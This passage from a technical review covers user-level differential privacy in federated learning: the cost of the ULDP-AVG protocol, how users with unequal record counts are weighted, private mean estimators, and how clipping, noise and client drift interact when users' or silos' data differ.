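Kato and colleagues prove that no party learns another silo's record counts from the protocol, assuming that the server and silos follow the rules and do not collude. If one silo gave the server the secret numbers r_u, the server could calculate every user's total. With only two silos, the total would also reveal the other silo's count. Kato and colleagues consider collusion unlikely because the silos are separate institutions, such as different hospitals, but the server's operator may not be as independent.

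### Running time and cheaper alternatives

The protocol ran in a realistic time on the HeartDisease and TcgaBrca tasks, whose models have fewer than 100 parameters. Kato and colleagues timed it on a laptop, for 10 users and for 100. The silos' local training took most of the time, because each silo must do an encrypted multiplication for every user and every parameter.

They then varied the number of parameters from 16 to 107 and the number of users from 10 to 40, using artificial data with three silos. Running time grew in proportion to each. The largest test needed about 2,100 encrypted multiplications per silo and round. Creditcard with 1,000 users and 4,000 parameters would need 4 million, and MNIST with 10,000 users and 20,000 parameters would need 200 million. Assuming very roughly that each multiplication takes 10 milliseconds on one processor core, a round would take 11 hours for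 the Creditcard model and 23 days for the MNIST model.

The tests in which better weights helped on Creditcard and MNIST used far larger models than the timing tests did. Kato and colleagues leave models with millions of parameters to future work, and suggest faster software, hardware accelerators or trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read. A trusted execution environment could compute the weights without encrypted arithmetic, but the silos would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

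Newer encryption research has mostly improved how clients' updates are combined privately, which is only part of the problem. *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) hides each client's gradient from the server and from other clients by having the server add gradients encrypted under a joint key. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) optimises encrypted averaging for cross-silo training. Either kind of method could hide the silos' totals, but a protocol must also hide a separate divisor for every user. No direct successor to Kato and colleagues' protocol seems to have appeared.

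Silos could also avoid the cryptography by dividing each user's record count by a public limit that no user's total exceeds, instead of by the user's actual total. Each silo could then compute its weights alone, and each user's weights would sum to at most one across silos. But light users would lose most of their influence while the noise stayed the same. This is because the largest total weight of any user sets the sensitivity, as *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023) shows for weighted clients. In the Zipf example with 100 users and a limit of 1,345 records, the average user would have less than a fifth of the influence that ULDP-AVG-w allows.

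## How much should a user with many records count against a user with few?

Under ULDP-AVG, the user with 1,345 records in the 100-user Zipf example can change the model no more than the user with 134 records can. Giving more weight to users with many records would make better use of their data, but the noise must be large enough to hide the most influential user's contribution, so it would grow for everyone. The right balance depends on what the model is for and on how much users differ.

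### Two averages

A company that tests a phone keyboard's word suggestions could report the acceptance rate as an average over users, which counts every person once, or as an average over records, which counts every suggestion once. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (Cummings, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) uses this example for the average over users.

Training involves the same choice. Let L_i be the model's error on user i's data, n_i that user's number of records, U the number of users and N the total number of records. The two possible targets are

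average over users = (1/U) · Σ_i L_i

average over records = Σ_i (n_i/N) · L_i.

The average over records exceeds the average over users by

Σ_i (n_i/N − 1/U) · L_i = Cov(n_i, L_i) / (N/U),

which is the covariance between record counts and errors, divided by the average count. The difference is zero if all users have the same number of records, or if the model does equally well on all of them. With skewed counts and users who differ, the targets coincide only if the two happen to be uncorrelated.

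Suppose the ten heaviest typists in the Zipf example accept 80 percent of suggestions and the other 90 accept 40 percent. The average acceptance rate is 44 percent over users but 51 percent over records, because the ten heaviest typists produce 27 percent of the records.

A company that wants to save as many keystrokes as possible needs the average over records, and one that wants the keyboard to work for most people needs the average over users. Cummings and colleagues describe the average over users as the standard objective in federated learning, although the original federated averaging algorithm weights clients by their record counts. Weighting users equally under differential privacy favors a model that does well on the average over users.

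### The capped weight in DP-FedAvg

McMahan and colleagues built a compromise into DP-FedAvg. User i gets the weight

w_i = min(n_i/ŵ, 1),

where ŵ is a record count that the analyst chooses. Below ŵ, the weight grows in proportion to the user's records, and above it the weight stays at 1. Unlike a contribution cap, ŵ deletes no records.

The server multiplies each clipped update by its weight, sums the results and divides by W, the sum of all users' weights. No weight exceeds 1, so no user can change the sum of updates by more than the clipping bound C. If every user takes part in every round, the noise on the average has a standard deviation of σC/W. Raising ŵ lowers the weights of users with few records, which reduces W and increases the noise.

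The next table applies this rule to 100 users with 25,000 records. It assumes that all records come from the same distribution, each user computes one gradient, and clipping never takes effect. The first row for each exponent uses equal weights, and the last uses weights proportional to record counts.

| Zipf exponent | ŵ | Heaviest user's weight relative to the lightest's | Privacy noise relative to equal weights | Sampling variance relative to record-count weights |
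|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 134 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1,345 | 10 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 48 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 250 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4,819 | 100 | 19 | 1 |

At a = 0.5, full weighting by record count makes the noise 5.4 times as large but reduces the sampling variance by only a fifth, which is worthwhile only if the noise is negligible to begin with. At a = 1, unequal weights offer a larger gain, but the noise also rises much faster.

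McMahan and colleagues never tested unequal weights. They gave each of the 763,430 users in their Reddit dataset exactly 1,600 tokens (words or punctuation marks), which made every weight 1. Their rule clips an update before weighting it, so a user with weight 0.1 can contribute at most C/10 even though the noise is scaled to a contribution of C. The privacy proof requires only a limit on the weighted update, so clipping could take the weights into account, but they left such rules to later work.

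### What extra records are worth when users are alike

A fixed clipping bound ignores the fact that averages over many records vary less. Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, used this to reduce the noise. They start with U users who each hold m records from the same distribution. To estimate a mean, their method works in two stages:

1. Each user averages their own records. These averages lie within a distance of roughly 1/√m of the true mean, and the method privately finds a short interval that contains them.
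2. The method clips every user's average to that interval, takes the overall average and adds noise in proportion to the interval's length divided by U.

Without the first stage, the noise would have to cover the whole range of possible values, however many records each user had. With it, the error from privacy falls as 1/(U√m), where U is the number of users and m is the number of records per user. Quadrupling the records per user halves this error, while quadrupling the users cuts it to a quarter. If the total number of records N is fixed, the error is proportional to 1/√(U·N), so spreading the same records over ten times as many users cuts it to about a third.

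Levy and colleagues extended the method to training, where it estimates a series of gradients instead of a single mean. The error added by privacy again falls as 1/√m for smooth losses, whether convex or non-convex, as is typical of neural networks. It falls as 1/m for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. If users' distributions can differ arbitrarily, more records per user bring no improvement. Levy and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting more users over collecting more records from the same ones, however similar the users are.

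They also proved a conjecture by Amin and colleagues that no private method can remove all error by collecting more data from the same people. With U users, the error stays above a constant times e^(−εU) even if everyone has infinitely many records. This limit matters only for very small groups or very strong privacy. The exponential factor is about 10⁻⁴⁴ for 100 users at ε = 1, but about 0.05 for 30 users at ε = 0.1.

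This work covers unequal counts only in a footnote, which replaces m with the median count. Cummings and colleagues explain that the underlying technique drops users with fewer records than the median and uses only that median number of records from each remaining user. In the Zipf example, this keeps about 9,500 of the 25,000 records at a = 0.5 and about 4,800 at a = 1.

### A ceiling on the value of one user

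Cummings and colleagues modelled users who differ in both their record counts and their behaviour. Each record is a yes or a no, such as whether the user accepted a suggestion. Each of user i's records is a yes with probability p_i, which comes from a distribution over users with mean p and variance σ_p². This σ_p is unrelated to the noise multiplier σ. The analyst wants to estimate p, the average over users.

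With p_i held fixed, the average of n_i records has variance p_i(1−p_i)/n_i. Averaging p_i(1−p_i) over users gives p(1−p) − σ_p². Adding σ_p² for the spread of p_i around p gives the variance of one user's average as an estimate of p:

V_i = p(1−p)/n_i + (1 − 1/n_i) · σ_p².

As a user's number of records grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches σ_p². As with silo weights, the best weights without privacy are proportional to the inverse variance, 1/V_i, so there is a limit to how much one user should count. The table shows this for p = 0.5 and σ_p = 0.1, where σ_p = 0.1 means that acceptance rates typically differ from the average by about ten percentage points.

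| Records of the user | Variance V_i | Best weight relative to a user with one record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 0.0124 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.0102 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 0.01 | 25 |

No user should count for more than 25 single-record users here, however many records they have. According to Cummings and colleagues, the best estimate is as precise, up to a constant factor, as one that uses at most 1/σ_p² records from each user.

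In the Zipf example with a = 0.5, the user with 1,345 records should get 10 times the weight of the user with 134 if users are identical. The ratio falls to 6.9 at σ_p = 0.01, 2.5 at 0.03 and 1.16 at 0.1. So with moderate differences between users and more than a hundred records each, equal weights are close to the best choice even without a privacy requirement.

### Truncated inverse-variance weights

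Privacy adds a second reason to limit heavy users. Cummings and colleagues clip each user's average to an interval around a rough estimate of p. The interval's length is proportional to √V_i, so it is shorter for users with more records, whose averages should land closer to p. A user's maximum influence is the weight times the length of the interval. With weights of 1/V_i, that influence is proportional to 1/√V_i, which still grows with the number of records. They therefore truncate the weights:

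w_i proportional to min(1/V_i, τ/√V_i).

The threshold τ caps every user's influence at the same level. The analyst chooses τ to minimise the sum of sampling variance and noise variance. A larger τ gives users with precise estimates more weight but adds noise.

Above the threshold, a user's weight still grows with the number of records, but more slowly. If users are alike, V_i is proportional to 1/n_i, and a user with 100 times as many records as another gets 10 times the weight when both are above the threshold. DP-FedAvg would give both the same weight because it clips their updates to the same length, even though the heavy user's update is more precise.

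Cummings and colleagues work through a case with strong skew, in which user i holds ⌈U/i⌉ records, meaning U/i rounded up. This is Zipf's law with a = 1. They take p between 1/3 and 2/3 and σ_p = 1/√U, so that users differ only slightly. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The total is about U·ln U records. The first user holds U of them, a share of about 1/ln U.
2. In an ordinary average over records, the first user could move the result by about 1/ln U. Noise that hides this causes an error of about 1/(ε·ln U), which hardly shrinks as users are added.
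3. With high probability, the first user's average lies within about √(ln U/U) of p. Clipping it to an interval of that length and multiplying by the share 1/ln U leaves an influence of about 1/√(U·ln U). The noise error is then about 1/(ε√(U·ln U)).
4. The sampling error of the best non-private estimate is also about 1/√(U·ln U). For constant ε, privacy therefore doesn't change how fast the error shrinks.
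5. Equal weights leave an error of at least order 1/√U, because half of the users have only two records and their averages are very imprecise.

These orders of magnitude omit constant factors, so the last column below gives a rough calculation for 10,000 users at ε = 1, with p = 0.5, known variances and clipping intervals eight standard deviations long.

| Method | Order of the error | Error with 10,000 users |
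|---|---|---|
| Average over records, noise for the full range | 1/(ε·ln U) | 0.14 |
| Equal weights | 1/√U | 0.0030 |
| Truncated weights with the best τ | 1/√(U·ln U) | 0.0020 |
| Best weights without privacy | 1/√(U·ln U) | 0.0017 |

Truncated weights beat the naive average by a factor of about 70, but they beat equal weights by a factor of only 1.5. With the best threshold, the heaviest user, who holds almost 10 percent of the records, gets about half a percent of the weight, which is still 50 times an equal share.

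The gain over the median technique can be larger. In another of their examples, all users behave alike, but √U of the U users hold U records each and the rest hold one. With 10,000 users, 100 of them hold 10,000 records each. Limiting everyone to the median of one record gives a variance of order 1/U, while truncated weights give 1/U^1.5. For 10,000 users, again ignoring constants, the typical error with truncated weights is about ten times smaller.

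In practice the analyst doesn't know p or σ_p² and must estimate them privately. The full algorithm splits users into three groups. The 10% with the fewest records each supply one record for a rough estimate of p. A small group with the most records, about (ln U)/ε users, provides the estimate of σ_p². The final average uses everyone else. Cummings and colleagues prove that the variance of this average is within a constant factor of what would be achievable if the variances were known, and that no unbiased private estimator can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

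The proof applies only if the ratio of the heaviest user's record count to the median count is below a limit. With 10,000 users and ε = 1, that limit is about 500. The worked example exceeds it, because the median user has two records and the heaviest has 5,000 times as many. The near-optimal error in that example applies to the version with known variances, and the guarantee for the practical algorithm doesn't cover the example.

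### When heavy users behave differently

All of this assumes that a user's number of records is independent of how that user behaves. Cummings and colleagues call the assumption natural in some settings and unlikely in others, such as when people who write more also write in a different style.

If the assumption fails, any weights that depend on record counts can bias the estimate of the average over users. In the keyboard example, weighting by records gives 51 percent, while the average over users is 44 percent. Equal weights avoid this bias but increase sampling error.

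Clipping causes a separate bias because it forces heavy users' rates into short intervals centred on an estimate from the tenth of users with the fewest records. If heavy typists accept 80 percent of suggestions and light typists accept 40 percent, clipping pulls the heavy typists' rates most of the way to 40 percent. The more records a user has, the narrower the interval and the larger the bias. The privacy guarantee still holds, since the noise covers the clipped values, so the analyst cannot detect the bias from ε.

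Cummings and colleagues conclude that if record counts and behaviour can be linked in any way, the best approach is to learn separately from each group of users with similar counts. Each group then has fewer users to mask any one person's contribution. If counts are strongly skewed, the top group may contain only a handful of users, and any useful estimate for them would need a weak privacy guarantee.

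### Limiting a user's pull instead of clipping

*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Mean Estimation under User-level Differential Privacy* (2024) replaces the clipping interval with a different way of averaging. An ordinary weighted average minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances to the users' averages. The Huber estimator uses squared distance only up to a threshold t_i for user i, and beyond it a penalty that grows linearly. This limits a user's pull on the result to w_i·t_i, where w_i is the user's weight, however distant their average is. The method then adds noise based on how much one user could change the result in datasets like the actual one.

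For unequal users, the weights and thresholds are

w_i proportional to min(n_i, n_c), and t_i proportional to 1/√min(n_i, n_c),

where the cap n_c is γ times the average number of records. The weights have the same shape as those of DP-FedAvg in 2017. The difference is that the threshold shrinks as the count grows, so a user's maximum pull rises only as the square root of the count and stops rising at the cap.

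The number γ measures imbalance. It must be large enough that users with more than γ times the average count hold at most half of all records. The theoretical bound on the squared error from noise grows in proportion to γ. The comparison is a two-stage method that uses Levy and colleagues' clipping and weights users by record count. Its squared error from noise grows with the square of γ₀, the largest count divided by the average. These two measures can be far apart:

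| Zipf example, 100 users | γ | γ₀ | γ₀² |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 1 | 5.4 | 29 |
| a = 1 | 2.4 | 19 | about 370 |

A single extreme user barely changes γ but can dominate γ₀, which explains most of the advantage. However, the bound on the Huber estimator's error holds only above a minimum number of users. When estimating a single number with ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵, an average of 250 records per user and γ = 1, that minimum is about 1,900 users, so the bound doesn't apply to either 100-user example.

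The experiment on imbalance assigned records so that the first i of n users together held a share of (i/n)^γ. At γ = 1 all users had the same count. At γ = 2 the counts rose linearly from almost nothing to twice the average, and at γ = 5 the heaviest user would have five times the average, close to the Zipf example with a = 0.5. The results appear only as curves, in which the two-stage method's error rose with γ while the Huber estimator's stayed much more stable. For this allocation γ₀ is about equal to γ, so the theory predicts that raising γ from 1 to 5 multiplies the squared error from noise by at most about 5 for the Huber estimator and by about 25 for the two-stage method.

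This test leaves out the case where the method should help most, when a few people have far more records than everyone else. It also doesn't compare the Huber estimator with truncated inverse-variance weights. The experimenters chose the best thresholds for each case, which requires knowing the true mean. An analyst with private data would have to set them in advance or use part of the privacy budget to choose them.

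In further tests, every user had the same number of records, up to 1,000, and there were 1,000 or 10,000 users. The two methods performed almost identically on one-dimensional uniform and bell-shaped data. The Huber estimator did better on data with extreme values, including incomes and salaries from US census data, because it avoids the bias that clipping causes when values are skewed.

### Public and private record counts

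The Huber estimator and the simpler version of Cummings and colleagues' algorithm treat the number of records per user as public. Under their definition of privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in the content of one user's records but not in their number. This guarantee is weaker than the one used in the rest of this report, where neighbouring datasets can also differ in whether a user's records are present. A hospital that relied on the weaker guarantee could reveal that a patient had 300 test results, even though it protected the content of those results.

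Public counts simplify the algorithm, which can compute weights, thresholds and noise levels directly from them. If counts are private, changing one user's count changes the sum of all the weights, and therefore everyone else's share. Even the published noise level could reveal that someone has unusually many records.

When the number of records per user must also be kept private, the algorithm of Cummings and colleagues privately estimates a cap near the top of the distribution of counts and adds noise to the sum of the weights. It then proposes a noise level and privately tests whether that level is high enough for all datasets close to the actual one. If the test fails, the algorithm uses its rough initial estimate of p instead.

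The total guarantee is (3ε, 2δ) because the steps use the privacy budget several times, and the analyst must know an upper limit on any user's count. The theory also allows less skew when counts are private. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the heaviest user may then hold up to ε²·U times the median count, where U is the number of users, compared with ε·U times when counts are public. With 10,000 users and ε = 0.1, the limit is 100 times the median instead of 1,000.

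Pla, Richard and Vono (2024), in *Distribution-Aware Mean Estimation under User-level Local Differential Privacy*, take a middle position, in which individual counts are private but their overall distribution is public. They study local differential privacy, where users don't trust the server and each adds noise before sending anything. Their method has two phases:

1. Half of the users vote on which short interval contains the mean, and each vote is randomised. Only users with at least a certain number of records cast real votes. The others send random ones, so a message doesn't reveal which group its sender belongs to.
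2. The other half send their averages with noise. Users with few records first shrink their average towards the middle of the winning interval, so that it probably fits inside. The server knows the distribution of counts, so it can correct for the average amount of shrinking.

For a large number of users, the squared error is, up to logarithmic factors,

1/(U · ε² · (average of √n_i)²).

So a user's contribution grows only with the square root of their record count. The Zipf example with a = 0.5 averages 250 records per user but is about as informative as an even split with 232. At a = 1, the equivalent falls to 167. The loss is much larger if 10 percent of users hold 10,000 records each and the rest hold one. The average is then about 1,000, but the data are only about as informative as an even split with 119 records per user.

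The interval can be as short as heavy users' precision allows only if enough of them vote. Their share of all users must exceed roughly 1/(ε√U), ignoring constants and logarithms, so one person with a million records adds very little.

In a simulation, Pla and colleagues gave 10,000 users either 100,000 or a million records each, at ε = 22/35 (about 0.63), and varied the proportion of users with each amount. Their method had lower error than two earlier ones, one built for single records and the other for equal counts. Every user had at least 100,000 records, so the simulation provides little evidence about people who have only a few.

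Keeping counts private is easier in DP-FedAvg than in mean estimation. Each weight min(n_i/ŵ, 1) depends only on that user's own data, and the sensitivity of the weighted sum is C whatever the counts are. The problem is the divisor W, which depends on everyone's counts and also sets the published noise level. One can replace W with a fixed public number. A poor guess then rescales the whole update, including the noise, but the server's learning rate can compensate. Mean estimation has no learning rate to correct such an error, which is partly why the private-count algorithm for means is much more complicated.

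### From means to neural networks

Each round of training on averaged gradients estimates a mean. The limit on how much a user with many records is worth should therefore apply to training too, because more records reduce the random variation in a user's average gradient but not its real differences from other users' gradients. The gains from shorter clipping intervals are harder to transfer to training.

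DP-FedAvg and ULDP-AVG clip updates by their distance from zero, whereas the mean estimators clip around an estimate of the common value. The table shows what happens as a user's number of records grows, using the example from the silo weights, where the true gradient has length 1 and single-record gradients are typically at a distance of 10 from it.

| Records of the user | Typical distance from the true gradient | Typical length |
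|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

As a user's record count m grows from 100 to 10,000, the distance between their average gradient and the true gradient falls tenfold, but the length of their average gradient falls by less than a third. A clipping bound measured from zero can't go much below 1 without clipping the true gradient itself. To get the full 1/√m improvement, the server would have to clip around an estimate of the current gradient, such as one based on earlier rounds.

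The formula for V_i doesn't describe updates from several steps of local training, because those updates aren't averages over records. The right scale also changes during training. McMahan and colleagues found that clipping bounds between 10 and 12.6 worked well early on, while 7.9 was better after about 4,900 rounds. Weights based on variances would therefore need repeated private estimates of those variances.

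The number of parameters is another obstacle. For a network with 4,000 parameters, about the size of Kato and colleagues' credit-card model, the Huber estimator's error bound is proven only for about 2.2 million users or more at ε = 1 for a single release, again with 250 records each and γ = 1. The estimator might work with fewer users, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Levy and colleagues' analysis does cover non-convex training, but it assumes smooth losses, gradients without extreme values and users whose data have nearly the same distribution.

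The experiments on the Huber estimator and on Pla and colleagues' method only estimated means. Kato and colleagues always gave every user the same total weight, and McMahan and colleagues' study used equal token counts. None of these experiments therefore measured how unequal weights between users affect a trained network.

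## What changes when users or silos have differently distributed data?

When users hold different kinds of data, local training moves the model in a different direction for each user. Clipping and privacy noise then harm the model more, because less of each update points in a direction that other users share.

### One round with two digits per user

Suppose each user has images of only two of the ten digits, and one user has equal numbers of 3s and 7s. At the start of training, the network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. Its last layer has one adjustable offset per digit, and raising an offset makes the network more likely to choose that digit. The gradient for an offset is the predicted probability minus the digit's share of the user's images. The first local step raises the offsets for 3 and 7 by about 0.4 times the learning rate and lowers the other eight by about 0.1 times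 the learning rate. A user with equal numbers of all ten digits would leave the offsets nearly unchanged.

When a client's data contains only 3s and 7s, more local epochs move its model further toward ruling out the other eight digits, because that is the easiest way to reduce its error. Researchers call this client drift.

If every digit is equally common, averaging removes these pulls on the offsets, because for any one digit 20 percent of users raise the offset by 0.4 and 80 percent lower it by 0.1. But clipping comes before averaging. Suppose a user's update has a part of length 1 that all users share, such as better detection of pen strokes, and a part of length 3, at right angles to it, that reflects the user's own digits. The whole update is about 3.2 long, so clipping at C = 1 shrinks both parts to 32 percent of their length. Averaging over many users then cancels most of the part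 that reflects their own digits and leaves a shared movement of about 0.32C.

The noise doesn't shrink to match, because its size depends on C. The table compares the two over 100 rounds at σ = 5 for a network with 20,000 parameters, about the size of the MNIST model in Kato and colleagues' experiments. It assumes the shared part points the same way every round.

| Users | Shared movement, users alike | Shared movement, two digits each | Length of accumulated noise |
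|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100C | 32C | 71C |
| 10,000 | 100C | 32C | 0.7C |

With 100 users, the signal is somewhat larger than the noise when users' data are distributed alike, but less than half the size of the noise when they are distributed differently. With 10,000 users, the signal is far larger than the noise in both cases.

### The two-digit MNIST experiment

Kato and colleagues tested differently distributed user data by limiting each MNIST user to at most two digit classes, with five silos and σ = 5. With 100 users, ULDP-AVG converged worse than in their other MNIST settings, but the problem was much smaller with 10,000 users. The restriction harmed non-private federated averaging and ULDP-GROUP-k less, because they train on all of a silo's records together. With 100 users, each silo holds about 12,000 images that cover all ten digits, so its update is not biased toward two digits.

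The comparison holds for ULDP-AVG at both fixed σ and fixed ε, because its ε doesn't depend on the number of users. For ULDP-GROUP-k, it holds only at fixed σ. That method was robust to differences between users, but its group-privacy ε was large when users had hundreds of records.

Kato and colleagues think that per-user training overfits to individual users, and that each user's overfitting matters less when there are more users. The toy example partly supports this. If the user-specific parts of the updates point in random directions, averaging over U users shrinks them to about 1/√U of their original length, which is 10 percent with 100 users and 1 percent with 10,000.

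Going from 100 to 10,000 users also cut the noise on each coordinate of the average update from 0.05C to 0.0005C. That is a hundredfold drop, compared with a tenfold drop in the residue, so lower noise alone could account for much of the improvement.

Records per user also fell, from 600 to 6. If a user's six images fall at random across five silos, about half of the non-empty local datasets contain one image and another 33 percent contain two, so they can't include more than two digits even when all users' data are distributed alike. The two-digit rule therefore hardly changes what ULDP-AVG trains on with 10,000 users. With 100 users, it replaces about 12 images of each digit per user in each silo with 60 images of each of two digits. The larger runs show that ULDP-AVG can learn from updates that each reflect one or two digits when the noise is low, but not that more users would fix the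 problem if each still had 600 images.

Kato and colleagues do not report two runs that would have distinguished these explanations. One is ULDP-AVG without noise on 100 two-digit users. The other is 10,000 users with σ = 500, which gives the same noise on the average update as 100 users with σ = 5.

### Differences between silos

Drift also occurs when silos differ, as when one hospital sees older patients than another. In the convergence theorem for ULDP-AVG, the part of the bound that measures this is

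15·L²·Q²·η_l²·h²/c,

where L limits how fast gradients change, Q is the number of local epochs, η_l is the local learning rate and c is a positive constant. The gradient for any user in any silo may differ from the overall gradient by at most h. Doubling the number of local epochs quadruples this term if the learning rate stays the same.

The growth disappears if the step size shrinks as the number of steps rises. Kato and colleagues recover the usual convergence speed of federated averaging by setting the step size η_l = 1/(√T·Q·L), where T is the number of rounds. The term then becomes 15h²/(cT), which doesn't depend on Q and shrinks as T increases. But smaller steps also make the updates smaller, so the noise is large relative to them unless the clipping bound C is reduced too.

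Kato and colleagues describe h as measuring the differences between silos, but their assumption applies to every combination of user and silo. A patient's data at one hospital can be unusual because the hospital, the patient, or both are unusual. Training on all of a hospital's data averages out the differences between its patients before the model drifts. ULDP-AVG trains on one patient at a time, so differences between patients cause drift as well as differences between hospitals.

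The two medical datasets used to test ULDP-AVG have real differences between hospitals. ULDP-AVG remained competitive on both at σ = 5, but the experiments never varied how much the hospitals differed. Shuffling records among the hospitals while keeping each hospital's size fixed would have shown how much these differences reduced accuracy.

When hospitals differ, the silo weights also affect whose patients the model fits. In the HeartDisease data, the Swiss hospital has 6 percent of the training records. If 50 users share the records uniformly, about 45 percent of them have at least one record there. With equal silo weights, the Swiss hospital can then supply about 14 percent of the largest possible total update, compared with about 6 percent when weights are proportional to record counts. The extra weight mostly adds sampling error if Swiss patients resemble the others, but shifts the model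 towards them if they don't.

### Clipping clients whose data differ

Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied the data and the clipping separately. Each client represented one user. In one split, every client had 500 images of handwritten digits, about 50 per digit. In the other, each client had about 230 images of each of two digits and five of each of the other eight. They added no noise in these runs, so σ and ε don't apply to the results.

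| Network | Accuracy without clipping, clients alike | Accuracy without clipping, clients different | Points lost to clipping, clients alike | Points lost to clipping, clients different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 98.20% | 95.60% | 0.19 | 3.60 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.61% | 95.43% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

ResNet-18, a newer design in which clients' updates had similar lengths, lost about four points to differences between clients but almost nothing to clipping. AlexNet lost more to clipping than to differences between clients. A result for one network may therefore not carry over to another.

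The second test, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, is better evidence about records per user than about different distributions. In the split labelled non-iid, each client had 50 images, five from each class, instead of 500 images with 50 from each class. By this description, the clients had fewer records but the same mix of classes. Clipping lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 7.30 points in the non-iid split and 4.83 in the other, and ResNet-18's by 1.55 and 0.53.

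Zhang and colleagues then added noise at a fixed ε, with 1,920 clients, of whom 80 took part in each round. On two-digit clients with 125 images each, the networks that coped best with clipping coped worst with noise:

| Network | Parameters | ε | Change from clipping, points | Further change from noise, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3.3 million | 1.5 | −1.47 | −0.16 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 1.5 | −0.35 | −1.62 |
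| ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 5 | +0.15 | −3.76 |

In its runs with noise, the study used only clients with differently distributed data for handwritten digits and only clients with similarly distributed data for CIFAR-10. It therefore measures how differences between clients interact with clipping, but not with noise.

### Why smaller steps are not a free cure

*Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* points out that plain gradient descent with clipping can fail to converge when clients have different data, even without noise. *An improved analysis of per-sample and per-update clipping in federated learning* finds that when whole updates are clipped, as in ULDP-AVG, training with small enough steps can still reach a point where the overall gradient is zero, though it takes more rounds.

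The two results are compatible because the learning rate affects the length of an update but not of a gradient. In Zhang and colleagues' example with three clients, the gradients at the best solution are −4, −2 and +6. Clipping the gradients at 1 moves the solution from 0 to ½, whatever the step size. With a local learning rate of 0.1 and one local step, the updates are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 long, so clipping them at 1 doesn't change them. ULDP-AVG can therefore avoid the bias by taking smaller steps, but ULDP-SGD clips gradients and would have to raise the clipping bound C.

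Differences between clients' data make the signal smaller relative to the noise, and any extra training rounds use more of the privacy budget. Theories that assume these differences are small may not account for this cost. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) criticises such assumptions because real clients can differ arbitrarily and because they hide the bias from clipping.

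### Adaptive clipping

Several recent methods change the clipping bound during training. *DP-LAC* starts from a private estimate of a good bound, then lowers the bound whenever the model's error on a public validation set falls:

C_t = C_{t−1} · min(1, v_{t−1}/v_{t−2}),

where v_t is the validation error after round t. The experiments fine-tuned a small language model for 200 rounds with 1,000 clients, under user-level privacy at a fixed ε of 2, 4 or 8. On a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative at ε = 2, accuracy was 67.7 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for a fixed bound. The fixed-bound method trained with only a third of the privacy budget, to pay for tuning the bound.

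Much of the advantage came from the public validation data. A variant that estimated the error privately from the clients reached only 55.0 percent on the same task. At ε = 4, the variant reached 73.7 percent, compared with 78.1 percent for the main method and 66.8 percent for the fixed bound.

*DP-LAC* assigned classes to clients with a Dirichlet distribution, a common way of making clients differ. A small Dirichlet parameter gives each client mostly one or two classes, and a large one gives all clients a similar mix. With ten classes, a parameter of 0.1 makes clients about as specialised as the two-digit MNIST users. *DP-LAC* used only 1.0 for its classification tasks, so its results don't show whether the method helps more or less as clients differ more. On a balanced two-class task, that setting gives the average client about 75 percent of its records in one class.

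The rule may not suit very different clients. It can lower C but never raise it, so C shrinks even if the validation error goes up and down without improving overall. Ten separate 10 percent drops in the error, each followed by a rise, would cut C to 35 percent of its starting value. Such swings could occur when different kinds of users take part in different rounds.

*Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (2025) compared clients with similar data and clients with different data under adaptive clipping, using a bound that rose during training. Accuracy was higher for clients with different data when no noise was added, and slightly higher for clients with similar data when it was. This fits the idea that noise does more harm when clients' data differ, but the experiments fixed ε at 100, 150 and 200, which is far too large to give meaningful privacy protection.

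### Correcting for drift

SCAFFOLD, a method from 2020, counters drift by having each client add a correction, called a control variate, to its local gradients (*Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients*, 2025). The ideal correction makes every client's gradient zero at the best overall solution. In the three-client example, the ideal corrections are +4, +2 and −6. They move every client's own optimum to 0, so the clients can train for any length of time without drifting apart.

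The clients have to estimate these corrections from earlier rounds, and the model they receive contains privacy noise. Suppose the noise shifts all three corrections by the same amount e. Because the clients' losses have different curvatures, their optima move by e, e/4 and e/36, and the average is off by about 0.43e. Plain averaging settles at 13/9, so SCAFFOLD is better only if e is below about 3.4, which is comparable to the gradients.

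Experiments show the same dependence on noise. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) compared private methods on CIFAR-10 using the image network ResNet-20. At ε = 0.5, DP-SCAFFOLD reached 49.8 percent accuracy, while DP-FedGD, a simpler method, reached 58.4 percent. At ε = 1, DP-SCAFFOLD was more than seven points behind the paper's own method, which adjusts the averaged update at the server. At ε = 5 and 10, DP-SCAFFOLD was competitive. The accuracy at a given ε depends on whether the guarantee covers a record or a person, but noise in the corrections is a problem in both cases.

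Error feedback corrects for clipping instead of drift. In a simple version, each client keeps a running estimate of its own gradient and sends only the clipped difference between the current gradient and that estimate. In the three-client example, if the model stays near 0, the estimates reach −4, −2 and +6 within six rounds. After that, the differences are too small to be clipped.

Each message still has length at most C, so the sensitivity per round doesn't change. But the server builds its estimate by adding up noisy messages, so after 100 rounds the accumulated noise is ten times as large as in one round. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* controls this noise by averaging over recent rounds at both the clients and the server. Its guarantee is for local differential privacy. Adapting the idea to ULDP-AVG would also require each silo to store a vector for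 every user, which is 200 million numbers per silo for the MNIST model with 10,000 users.

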